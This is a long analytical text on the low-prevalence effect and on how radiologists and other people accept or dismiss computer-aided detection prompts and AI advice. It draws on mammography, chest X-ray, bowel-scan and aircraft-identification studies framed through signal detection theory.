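The model predicts that as targets become rarer, people will need stronger evidence before reporting one, even when no machine prompts them. Jeremy Wolfe's team tested this in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that participants missed 7% of the targets when they appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

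Radiologists at work also seem to miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during screening, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

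The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were not live patients, and Evans and colleagues argue that this should have motivated them to be more careful in the clinic, if anything. But clinics also have interruptions and queues. The error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have gathered poorer evidence in the clinic and also required stronger evidence before calling a case abnormal. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), as a stricter criterion would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

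The radiologists changed their criterion much less than an ideal user would. If both errors stay as harmful as before, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% should move the criterion by about three standard deviations, but the pooled error rates imply a move of about 0.4. Evans and colleagues call the low-prevalence effect "probably adaptive" under most circumstances, but worry that it may not be in medical screening. On these figures, the radiologists in the clinic were still far more willing to recall patients than an ideal user would have been, unless they cared much more about misses there than in the laboratory.

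*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with a standardised effect of 1.80, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

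The effect was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. This fits the model, since people need to know that targets are rare before they can adjust. It also suggests that laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem for radiologists, who seldom get immediate feedback. In some tasks where people categorize single items without feedback, they do the opposite and start to count more items as members of the rare category, which an ideal user who knew the prevalence would not do.

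People also seem to weigh the consequences of a miss differently from prevalence. Under the ideal rule, the criterion stays about the same if a target becomes ten times rarer but ten times worse to miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that prevalence had the stronger influence when it conflicted with reward, although a higher reward for the rare target helped people find it.

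### Targets that people never looked at

In the model so far, the user gathers the same evidence every time and then applies a criterion. But people who are searching also decide when to stop looking. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that when targets are rare, people both demand more evidence before reporting one and give up sooner. Kunar describes eye-tracking by Rich and colleagues that supports the claim about giving up sooner. When targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target.

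Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation in displays that change over time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, many misses have little to do with ambiguous evidence or a strict criterion, and lowering the criterion would not help someone whose attention had lapsed.

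In earlier work, Kunar's team trained people with no medical background to look for cancers in mammograms. Correct prompts helped them, but they missed many more cancers when the prompt was in the wrong place or absent. The team attributed this to over-reliance on the prompts. The 2022 experiments used a similar task, with cancers in 100 of 1,000 mammograms. Sixty of the cancers had a correct prompt, 20 had a prompt in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the 900 healthy mammograms had a false prompt.

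On these numbers, only 20 of the 695 mammograms without a prompt contained a cancer, or 2.9%. The odds against a cancer are 9 to 1 without any aid and about 34 to 1 when the aid gives no prompt, so an ideal user should require a likelihood ratio nearly four times as high before reporting a cancer. Extra misses on unprompted cancers show over-reliance only if they exceed what this shift would produce.

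But the simple model also fits this task poorly because most misses probably came from incomplete search. Kunar chose cancers that were clearly distinguishable once a person looked directly at them. She also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of the image on their first pass when they knew prompts would follow.

Searching less could still be sensible if looking takes effort and an unmarked area rarely contains anything. An ideal user would then decide how much to search as well as what criterion to use, and the calculation would have to include the value of the user's time. Without that extension, the model can't explain why the same bowel software helped radiologists more in second reading than in concurrent reading, even though the marks carried the same information in both.

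### When an error counts as bias

In signal detection terms, we can't infer bias from a single accepted false prompt or missed target. We have to compare the person's criterion with the ideal one, which depends on the prevalence of targets, the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, the person's d′ and the relative seriousness of the errors. Someone whose criterion after a prompt is too low accepts too many false prompts, while someone whose criterion is too high dismisses too many true ones, which may be disuse. If the criterion after silence is too high, the person makes more omission errors than the machine's record justifies.

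The mammogram readers who were unaware that their software had become much worse may have set a sensible criterion for the software they thought they had. If so, telling them how accurate the software was would help them more than warning them about bias.

Skitka's flight simulator avoids most of these difficulties, because students who consulted its instruments had no overlapping curves to contend with.

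In Halligan's bowel trial, whether the radiologists were biased depends on how often they accepted false prompts, which nobody measured accurately. The acceptance rates estimated earlier, about 26% for useful prompts on polyps of 6 mm or more and 0.2% for false prompts, correspond to a d′ of about 2.2 and a demanded likelihood ratio of about 50. Each radiologist saw roughly 20 of these useful prompts and 1,500 false ones, so the odds against a prompt being useful were about 75 to 1. Dividing 75 by 50 suggests that the radiologists treated a missed polyp as only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Patients and professionals together had put the figure at six, so by that standard the radiologists were too strict. But if they accepted 1% of the false prompts, the same calculation gives a ratio of about six, which would mean they dismissed most of the useful prompts without bias.

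## Are correct prompts dismissed from distrust or because the target is not recognised?

Nobody recorded how the radiologists in Halligan's study responded to each prompt. Other researchers have recorded this for breast, chest and bowel images, and some found that readers dismissed most of the correct prompts that could have helped them.

Readers can dismiss a correct prompt because they distrust the software or because they don't recognise the target. A reader who distrusts the software barely looks at the prompted location, or applies too strict a criterion to it. A reader who doesn't recognise the target looks properly but mistakes it for something harmless because their d′ is too low. If distrust is responsible, readers should dismiss more correct prompts when false ones are more common, even if the targets stay the same. If poor recognition is responsible, dismissals should depend on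 what the targets look like, and readers should make similar mistakes about the same targets when there are no prompts.

### The 71% figure

*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) provides the best-known count. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, a trade-press account of the study, earlier work had shown that software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed, but not that radiologists would recognise them once they saw the marks.

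Robert Nishikawa's team at the University of Chicago collected 300 film mammograms. In 234 cases the woman had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. In the other 66, a radiologist in ordinary practice had missed a cancer that at least one of two radiologists could see in retrospect. Eight radiologists rated each case, then checked the marks of a CAD system that was state of the art in 2003 and rated the case again.

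On average, each reader overlooked 13 tumours that the software then marked correctly. They accepted 3.75 of those prompts and ignored 9.25, or 71%. Their sensitivity rose from 55% to 61%, but it would have reached about 75% if they had accepted all 13.

The choice of cases raises the dismissal rate. One radiologist had already missed every cancer in the set, and the 71% covers only those that a second radiologist then missed. Many of these must have been hard to recognise, with or without a mark. Still, the eight radiologists found more than half of the cancers in the full set unaided, so the cancers were not impossible to recognise in general.

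People often misstate the result. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises it as radiologists ignoring more than two thirds of "the prompts provided by the system". But the software also made about 600 false marks, and the radiologists were right to ignore nearly all of them. The abstract of *Clinically missed cancer* now has a corrected conclusion, that radiologists "failed to recognize a correct computer prompt in 71% of missed cancer cases". Even this wording needs care, because the 71% applies only to the overlooked cancers that the software had marked. Each radiologist overlooked about 30 cancers at first, and 9.25 is only about a third of 30.

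The abstract's results section still describes radiologists as "ignoring" the prompts, while the corrected conclusion says they failed to recognise the prompts. These are different explanations, and the count alone doesn't show which is correct.

It does rule out the crudest kind of distrust, which is ignoring prompts without looking at what they mark. With CAD, each radiologist recalled about ten more women, and 3.75 of the additional findings were cancers, which leaves about six healthy women. Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an early report of the study, puts the increase among healthy women at nine. Either way, the radiologists accepted roughly 1% to 1.5% of the false prompts and 29% of the useful true ones, so they must have been examining the marked places. Halligan's radiologists were too, since they accepted an estimated 26% of the useful prompts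 on larger polyps.

### Why other studies give much lower rates

CADET II, a British trial of more than 30,000 women in ordinary breast screening, seems to contradict Nishikawa's result. For most of the women, one reader using CAD and a pair of readers without it each judged the same mammogram. AuntMinnie reports that among 201 cancers with known prompt data, readers using CAD recalled 160 and ignored 16 that the software had marked correctly.

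Those figures need some untangling. If the reader had recalled only 160 of the 201, 41 cancers would have gone home. Yet the reader with CAD missed only 29 of the trial's 227 cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*. The 160 are therefore probably the correctly marked cancers that the reader did recall. That makes 176 correctly marked cancers in all, of which the reader dismissed 16, or 9%. (An earlier analysis of the trial gave 12%.)

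A study of chest X-rays falls between the two. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012), five trainee radiologists and one experienced radiologist looked for nodules, which are small lumps in the lung. Each read 140 patients' images, first without the software's marks and then with them. The software correctly marked 32 of the 56 nodules, so the six readers saw 192 correct marks in total. They dismissed 32 of these 192 marks, or 17%.

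Most of the gap between 71% and 9% arises because the studies counted different prompts. Nishikawa's team counted only prompts on cancers that the reader had just overlooked. The other two studies counted every correct prompt, including those on targets that the reader had already found. Readers rarely reject a mark that confirms their own finding, so including these prompts lowers the rate. AuntMinnie's *CARS* reports that Nishikawa defended his choice at a conference, arguing that the cancers radiologists miss are "the ones that CAD can have an effect on".

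In De Boo's study, the dismissal rate could be 17% or about 80%, depending on the denominator. When readers could only add findings, the marks raised sensitivity from 65% to 69% in the first half of the study and from 70% to 71% in the second, which is about eight additional nodules across six readers. If nearly all of the 32 dismissed marks were on nodules the reader had not reported unaided, the readers faced about 40 useful prompts and dismissed about 80% of them. De Boo and colleagues also cite a chest X-ray study by de Hoop's team that counted only correct marks on tumours the readers had first missed. Readers rejected 46 of those 59 marks, or 78%.

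| Study | Correct prompts counted | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| de Hoop's team, chest X-rays | On tumours the reader had first missed | 78% |
| Nishikawa and colleagues, mammograms | On cancers the reader had first missed | 71% |
| De Boo and colleagues, chest X-rays | All | 17% |
| CADET II, mammograms | All, on cancers that either reading method detected | 9% |

Another reason the CADET II rate is too low is that its 227 cancers included only those that the reader with CAD, the pair of readers, or both had detected. If the reader dismissed a correct mark and the pair also missed the cancer, that cancer wasn't counted.

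Wrongly dismissed prompts are even harder to detect in routine practice. *Computer Aided Detection of Colorectal Polyps at CT Colonography* followed routine bowel scans in which the software marked 114 of the 129 polyps of 6 mm or more. The researchers found three marked polyps that radiologists had dismissed as false prompts, which would put the dismissal rate below 3%. But they found these three because the patients had a colonoscopy. A patient whose only polyp had a mark that the radiologist rejected would normally not have had a colonoscopy, so the dismissal would not have been counted.

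Another study of cancers missed at screening supports the higher figures. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The software marked 16 of the 31. Without CAD, the radiologists identified a cancer in 32.2% of their readings of cancer cases; with it, 42.1%. If their misses and the software's were independent, the software marked a cancer they would otherwise have missed in about 35% of these readings, and they acted on 28% of those prompts. That implies they dismissed 72%, though the figure could be anywhere from about half to four fifths if the misses overlapped more or less.

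However, readers sometimes accept most of the useful prompts. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD improves polyp detection* describes four readers who looked for 11 polyps in 20 bowel scans. Without the software, they missed 42% of the polyps. The software marked all the polyps they missed, and the readers then accepted 75% of those marks.

They also accepted 23% of the false marks. The two rates together give a d′ of about 1.4, compared with about 1.7 for Nishikawa's radiologists. The bowel readers were much more willing to accept a mark, possibly because half of the scans contained polyps, but they were apparently no better at telling true marks from false ones. With so few polyps this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to treat a dismissal rate as a measure of how well people recognise targets.

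### What the dismissed targets looked like

In the chest X-ray study, 78% of the dismissed true marks were on nodules of low or very low visibility. Comparing the dismissals with the number of marks in each group makes the pattern clearer. The readers dismissed none of roughly 100 correct marks on highly visible nodules, about one in six on moderately visible ones, more than a third on faint ones, and about three quarters on very faint ones. (These rates are approximate because the published percentages don't quite add up to 32 marked nodules.)

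The same readers used the same software throughout, so general distrust would have affected all four groups. It evidently didn't stop anyone from accepting a mark on a nodule they could see clearly. But a reader with too strict a criterion would also reject the faint nodules first, because they provide the least evidence. The gradient therefore shows that dismissals depended on the evidence, but not whether readers required too much of it.

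De Boo and colleagues distinguish between two reasons readers miss nodules. Sometimes a reader misses an obvious nodule through inattention, and a mark fixes this easily. But the reader has to distinguish a faint nodule from the ribs and blood vessels around it, and a circle drawn on the image doesn't help with that.

In CADET II, too, the dismissal rate varied with the cancer's appearance. The reader dismissed 5% of the correct marks on masses, 10% of those on microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), and four of the seven on distortions, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape without an obvious lump. The reader also ignored 12 of 31 subtle cancers. If these 12 are among the 16 dismissals, the reader dismissed only four of the roughly 145 more obvious cancers with correct marks.

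The readers' apparent inconsistency nevertheless puzzled Fiona Gilbert, who presented the results. Her team's earlier analysis had found no obvious difference in visibility between the cancers that only the pair recalled and those that only the reader with CAD recalled. But that comparison was unlikely to show a difference, because either the pair or the reader with CAD had missed each of these cancers. If subtle cancers are easy to miss, both groups should contain many of them.

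The trial included only detected cancers, so the pair must have recalled each of the 16 that the reader with CAD dismissed, and none of these was invisible. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010) reports that the pairs recalled more of the distortions in particular. This could mean that the single readers had become wary of marks, but a second reader also catches some borderline cases that any one reader would miss on a given day.

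Nishikawa's team found another pattern that either cause could explain. A mammogram shows each breast from two angles, and a tumour was often visible in both views while the software marked it in only one. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject the correct prompt in these cases. Diagnostic Imaging's report attributes this to such cancers often being very subtle, which would be a failure of recognition. But a radiologist might also expect the software to mark a real tumour in both views, and count the missing mark as evidence against the other. That would be distrust of a particular mark, and it would be reasonable if harmless places also tend to get only one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same targets with one mark and with two, as a bowel-scan experiment described in Health Imaging's *AR* did.

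The software often marks a mass in only one view. It did so for 65% of masses in work by Stamatia Destounis's team, also described by Diagnostic Imaging.

### Why larger polyps were dismissed more often

Stuart Taylor's team studied dismissed bowel polyps. The researchers took 111 software-marked polyps of at least 6 mm from three earlier studies, which had 25 readers in total. Two new radiologists, who didn't know how the original readers had done, graded each polyp's size, shape and surroundings.

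All of the original readers had found 25 of the polyps without CAD. Each of the other 86 had been missed by at least one reader. For 50 of these, CAD helped at least one more reader to find the polyp, and for the other 36 it helped nobody.

The polyps that readers missed unaided were smaller and more often covered by tagged fluid. Patients swallow a contrast agent before the scan so that leftover liquid in the bowel shows up white, and a polyp under this liquid doesn't have its usual outline. HealthExec's *Why do rads often dismiss polyps correctly identified by CAD* reports that the larger a missed polyp was, the more likely readers were to reject the correct prompt marking it. Taylor's team called this "counterintuitive".

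Their explanation is that readers find most large polyps without help, so the large ones they miss are unusual, often flat or irregular. A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the effect of size.

1. Of 100 large polyps, 90 have an ordinary shape and 10 are flat. An unaided reader misses two ordinary ones and eight flat ones.
2. Of 100 small polyps, 90 are again ordinary and 10 flat. The reader misses 45 ordinary ones and eight flat ones.
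3. The software marks them all. Whatever a polyp's size, the reader accepts 40% of the useful prompts on ordinary polyps and 10% of those on flat ones.
4. The reader therefore accepts 16% of the useful prompts on large polyps (1.6 of 10) and 35% of those on small ones (18.8 of 53).

In this example, the reader dismisses 84% of the useful prompts on large polyps and 65% of those on small ones, even though polyp size has no effect on the decision.

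The way the researchers defined success could have added to the effect. They counted a polyp as helped if at least one reader found it with CAD, so a polyp missed by more readers had more chances to count. If each reader accepts 30% of useful prompts, a large polyp missed by one reader has a 30% chance of being counted as helped, while a small polyp missed by six readers has an 88% chance. Unless the analysis adjusted for how many readers had missed each polyp, CAD would appear to help less with large polyps even if they had ordinary shapes.

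Neither explanation involves distrust. Nothing suggests that readers trust the software less when it marks something large, and flat polyps look more like folds in the bowel wall than other polyps do.

### Where the readers' eyes went

Eye tracking can show whether distrustful readers skip the marked places altogether. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues analysed the errors in an eye-tracking experiment, apparently the one by Halligan and others. Its 42 readers watched short videos of the inside of a bowel with and without CAD marks.

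In 97% of cases where readers missed a polyp, they had looked at it. Plumb and colleagues compared the polyps that readers often saw and dismissed with those they rarely got wrong. The often-dismissed polyps were smaller (5.4 mm on average, compared with 8.2 mm) and stood out less. Readers also looked at them for less of the time they were on screen (29%, compared with 43%).

The gap in viewing time was there with or without CAD, which is fairly strong evidence against distrust as the main cause of these errors. Distrust of the marks can't explain why a radiologist dismisses an unmarked polyp, so if the same polyps get the same brief looks when no marks are present, something about the polyps is probably responsible. Plumb and colleagues, as quoted by Health Imaging, concluded that the inspections were "too cursory to allow correct characterization", even when the software had marked the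 polyp correctly.

The direction of cause is less certain than that sentence suggests. Readers may have misjudged the polyps because they looked too briefly, or moved on quickly because the polyps didn't look like polyps to them. In the second case, telling them to look longer might not help much. Diagnostic Imaging's *Rads Should Rely on Decision-Making, Not Detection, Skills* also raises the possibility that readers look at a polyp without consciously noticing it. In a moving view of a narrow tube, readers would find it hard not to look at nearly everything at some point.

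The videos also gave readers little opportunity to develop distrust of the marks. They were short, a polyp appeared in every one, and readers couldn't stop to study a mark. In a full scan with a dozen false marks, readers choose how long to spend on each, and those who expect another false one may look only briefly.

### Changing the marks or the reader's trust in them

A more direct test keeps the targets the same and changes the number of false marks around them. Taylor's team varied the false marks on bowel scans in two studies, published in 2008 and 2009. In the 2009 study they held the detector's sensitivity at 100%, meaning it marked every polyp, so only its false marks could give readers reason to distrust it. In Zheng's mammography experiments, the software's rate of missed cancers varied too.

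Even this design can't fully isolate distrust, because 20 false marks take longer to check than five. If readers found fewer polyps when there were 20 false marks, they might have become sceptical or just tired. A null result is easier to interpret. If readers accept as many true marks among 20 false ones as among five, distrust that builds up during the session can't be having much effect, although they may already have been distrustful after years of using such software.

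CADET II provides a rough version of this comparison from ordinary screening. The number of marks on a mammogram had no apparent effect on whether the reader dismissed the correct one, but with only 16 dismissals, the analysis could have missed a small or moderate effect. Readers also probably trust or distrust the software as a whole rather than case by case, so those who had lost faith in it might dismiss marks at the same rate however many a mammogram had.

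De Boo's team suspected that readers reject correct marks because they have too little experience with the software to be confident in it, so the team tried to increase their trust through feedback. After every 35 patients, a researcher went through the cases with each reader, pointing out where the nodules were, which marks had been right and how the reader had responded. The readers still dismissed as many true marks in the second half of the study as in the first, 16 in each.

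De Boo and colleagues concluded that short-term feedback doesn't help readers tell true marks from false ones. This result is a weaker test of distrust than it seems, because accurate feedback on this software wasn't especially reassuring. A typical set of 35 patients had eight correct marks and 65 false ones. A reader who reviewed them all would learn that the software found some faint nodules, but also that nearly nine in ten marks were wrong. The feedback might have raised readers' trust in the software, lowered it or left it about the same, but nobody measured this.

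The feedback also served as training in recognition, but it did not improve recognition either. However, the readers had seen only 70 patients by the halfway point, and De Boo and colleagues mention an estimate that learning to use CAD in mammography takes about two years.

### Useful prompts are too rare to learn from

Nishikawa gives distrust a larger role than most of these results suggest. As Yeager reports in *In CAD We Trust?*, his argument starts from how rarely radiologists see the software help. Of 1,000 women screened, about four have cancer, and the radiologist may miss one of the four. The software makes about two false marks per woman, so the radiologist sees about 2,000 false marks for every one that could reveal a missed cancer.

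Even that ratio holds only if the software marks the missed cancer and the radiologist recognises it. In the 2012 study, the software marked about 13 of the 30 cancers that each radiologist overlooked, and the radiologist accepted 29% of those marks. At these rates, a radiologist would read about 8,000 mammograms and see 16,000 false marks for each cancer the software helped to find. Nishikawa and colleagues estimate that a radiologist would read "several thousand" mammograms before finding the software useful.

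Distrust is therefore partly a result of failed recognition. A radiologist who takes a correct mark for a false one counts it as one of the software's mistakes. In the 2012 study, about one prompt in 47 was useful, but each radiologist recognised only about one in 160 as useful. Useful prompts seemed more than three times rarer to the radiologists than they were. This gave them a reason to look less carefully at the next mark, which would make them recognise even fewer useful ones.

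Ordinary work would do little to correct this impression, because further tests show whether an accepted prompt was right, but nobody checks the prompts that radiologists reject. Nishikawa suggests that clinics review the mammograms of all the cancers they missed, and he is almost certain they would find some that the software had marked. A later commentary, *Importance of Better Human-Computer Interaction in the Era of Deep Learning* (Nishikawa and Bae, 2017), discusses how radiologists and software work together, using mammography CAD as its example.

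Radiologists also complain about what the software leaves unmarked. Its designers try to make it mark cancers but not harmless areas that look suspicious. A radiologist who notices one of these harmless areas without a mark may conclude that the software misses cancers, although it was right not to mark the area.

All of this explains why a radiologist might never come to trust CAD, but it is less clear that distrust caused the dismissals in Nishikawa's experiment. About a fifth of the women had cancer, and useful prompts were far more common than in screening, yet the radiologists still rejected 71% of these useful prompts. They could have brought their distrust from the clinic, which would fit the finding that less experienced radiologists relied on the software more and ignored fewer correct prompts. But the selection effect that made large polyps look odd could also explain this finding.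 If experienced radiologists find more cancers unaided, the ones they still miss are harder to recognise, so they would reject more of the correct prompts for those cancers even if they trusted the software as much as less experienced radiologists do.

It is also debatable whether the radiologists were too strict. If radiologists with the same d′ of about 1.7 relaxed their criterion enough to accept half of the useful prompts instead of 29%, they would also accept between 4% and 5% of the false ones, up from a little over 1%. Among 1,000 screened women, they would accept about 65 more false prompts and, if the software marks the missed cancer, find an average of about 0.2 more cancers. That is roughly 300 more accepted false prompts for each additional cancer found. The patients surveyed for the bowel study, who would have accepted 2,250 false positives to find one more cancer, might think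 that worthwhile, but a clinic that has to keep its recall rate down might not.

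## Which error is more common when both are measured in the same people

In Nishikawa's experiment, each radiologist dismissed about nine correct prompts on overlooked cancers and accepted six to nine false ones. The two errors were about equally common in number, but false prompts vastly outnumbered useful ones, so the error rate was much higher on the useful prompts.

Most studies measure only one of the two errors. Researchers who expect people to defer to advice give them wrong advice and count how often they follow it, while those who worry about ignored warnings count how often people dismiss correct ones. To compare the two errors, researchers have to give the same people both correct and wrong advice and know what each person would have answered alone.

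### Answering, seeing advice and revising

In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees advice that is sometimes wrong, and then keeps or changes the answer. With two possible answers, there are four situations.

| First answer | Advice | Error the person can make |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Abandoning a right answer that the advice confirmed (rare) |
| Right | Wrong | Switching, and so following wrong advice |
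| Wrong | Right | Not switching, and so rejecting correct advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeping a wrong answer that the advice confirmed |

The two middle rows give the two rates:

rate of following wrong advice = switches to the wrong answer ÷ cases where wrong advice contradicted a right first answer

rate of rejecting correct advice = wrong answers kept ÷ cases where correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer

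Accepting a prompt that falsely indicates a target is an error of commission, and rejecting one that correctly indicates a target means dismissing a true prompt.

Which error looks more common can depend on whether each is divided by the number of chances to make it or by the total number of cases. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the advice is right 90% of the time, and the two err independently. In 1,000 cases, wrong advice contradicts a right answer 80 times, and correct advice contradicts a wrong answer 180 times. If the person follows the wrong advice in 40 of those 80 cases and rejects the correct advice in 54 of the 180, the error rates are 50% and 30%. As shares of all 1,000 cases, they are 4.0% and 5.4%, so rejecting correct advice looks more common.

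Trials in which the advice agrees with the person's first answer should be left out of the denominators of both error rates, because someone who keeps an answer that the AI has just confirmed has not rejected any advice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 lay people to choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms, played them a spoken AI recommendation, and let them choose again. The participants changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation differed from their first choice and in 1.2% when it matched.

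The researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong, so their experiment gives no error rates, but it helps show how closely the two rates are linked. People who switch 45.7% of the time when advice contradicts them, and can't tell good advice from bad, will follow 45.7% of the wrong advice and reject 54.3% of the correct advice. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who can't tell the difference, so rejecting correct advice will be the more common error among those who switch less than half the time, whatever they think of machines.

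Neither rate covers the case in the last row of the table. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that this case occurred in Rosbach's pathology experiment, where an AI estimate reinforced an expert's mistake by matching it.

The choice of cases also matters, because a case that an AI gets wrong may be hard for everyone. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI had got wrong even when they saw no AI advice. Researchers can control for this by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice, or by having people judge the same cases without advice.

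### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong and measured both errors. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). To match the cadets, they kept only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

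Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more, five easier and five harder, under time pressure. After most first answers, they saw a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their answer.

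Kahn and colleagues measured the errors only in the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, because participants could check that advice against the guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues concluded that rejecting correct advice was a much more common error than following wrong advice, among both cadets and the public. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They rejected correct advice about as often as the public, although the researchers had expected them to reject it less.

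The real gap is probably smaller, because both percentages use the same denominator. The 1,592 and 516 rounds are close to the total number of easier rounds with algorithmic advice, and only about half of that advice was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, about twice the rates in the table.

The figures for rejection have a different problem, because they apparently include people who were already right and were then confirmed by the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. If about half of the advice was correct, the public's 718 rejections would be about 90% of the correct advice, and the cadets' 229 about 89%. Rejection can't have been that common, since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and would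 often have been right before the advice came.

We can roughly correct for this.

1. About 796 of the public's rounds and 258 of the cadets' had correct advice. Subtracting the supposed rejections leaves about 78 and 29 rounds in which participants switched to the right answer.
2. Adding the switches to wrong answers gives 221 for the public and 49 for the cadets.
3. Advice that is right at random half the time contradicts the first answer in half of the rounds, however accurate that answer is. The public therefore switched in 221 of about 796 contradictions, or 28%, and the cadets in 49 of 258, or 19%.
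4. To separate the two errors, assume that first answers were as accurate as in practice (52% for the public and 77% for the cadets). The public then followed 35% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and rejected 80% of the correct advice. For the cadets, the figures are 10% and 51%.

Rejection is still the more common error in both groups, and would remain so unless first answers were right more than about 87% of the time. But the cadets no longer look as resistant to correct advice as the public. This comparison is shaky because the 29 switches are a small difference between two larger numbers, one of them an estimate. The public's practice score was also barely better than guessing.

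It is also debatable whether the participants were wrong to resist. In a task with two answers, an algorithm that is right half the time provides no information, so an ideal user who knew this would ignore all of its advice, including the correct advice. The participants knew only what the researchers had told them about the algorithm's testing. The experiment therefore shows more about how people respond to an algorithm's description than about how well they use an algorithm that works.

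Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. Distrust caused by false alarms is an unlikely explanation here, since participants got only a few pieces of advice from the algorithm. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

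The cadets had learned about AI and military decisions at West Point, and the researchers suggest that this helped them resist wrong advice. But they also took the survey three years later, were more often male and had much higher practice scores. The statistical model adjusted for sex and practice score, but it can't isolate the effect of their training. No lives depended on the answers, and the cadets earned 0.1% of the points in a course for finishing the survey, which took about 12 minutes.

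In combat, rejecting correct information can be as deadly as following a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down a civilian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

Professionals can also make too little use of a good AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without seeing the estimates of an academic AI system published in 2019. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

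By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but made them no more accurate on average. The patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log of final odds = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

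If the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading are independent, an ideal user would have b and d both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b, the weight on the AI, and 0.88 for d, the weight on the radiologist's own reading. Agarwal and colleagues use the term *automation neglect* for giving the machine too little weight relative to oneself.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent. If the radiologist's estimate and the AI's output are independent, the chance should rise to 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%.

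Yet 34% can also be too high. The AI and the radiologist work from the same X-ray, so the AI's output may reflect a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If the output adds nothing new, the estimate should stay at 20%. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists treated the AI as an independent source when it wasn't. The same person can therefore react too little to an AI in general but too much when its output repeats what they already know.

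This helps explain the lack of improvement. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of an abnormality close to zero, but did harm in the middle of the range. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them.

Stated distrust doesn't explain the low weight very well. The researchers had told the radiologists how the AI compared with specialists, and afterwards only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI advice, also found automation neglect.

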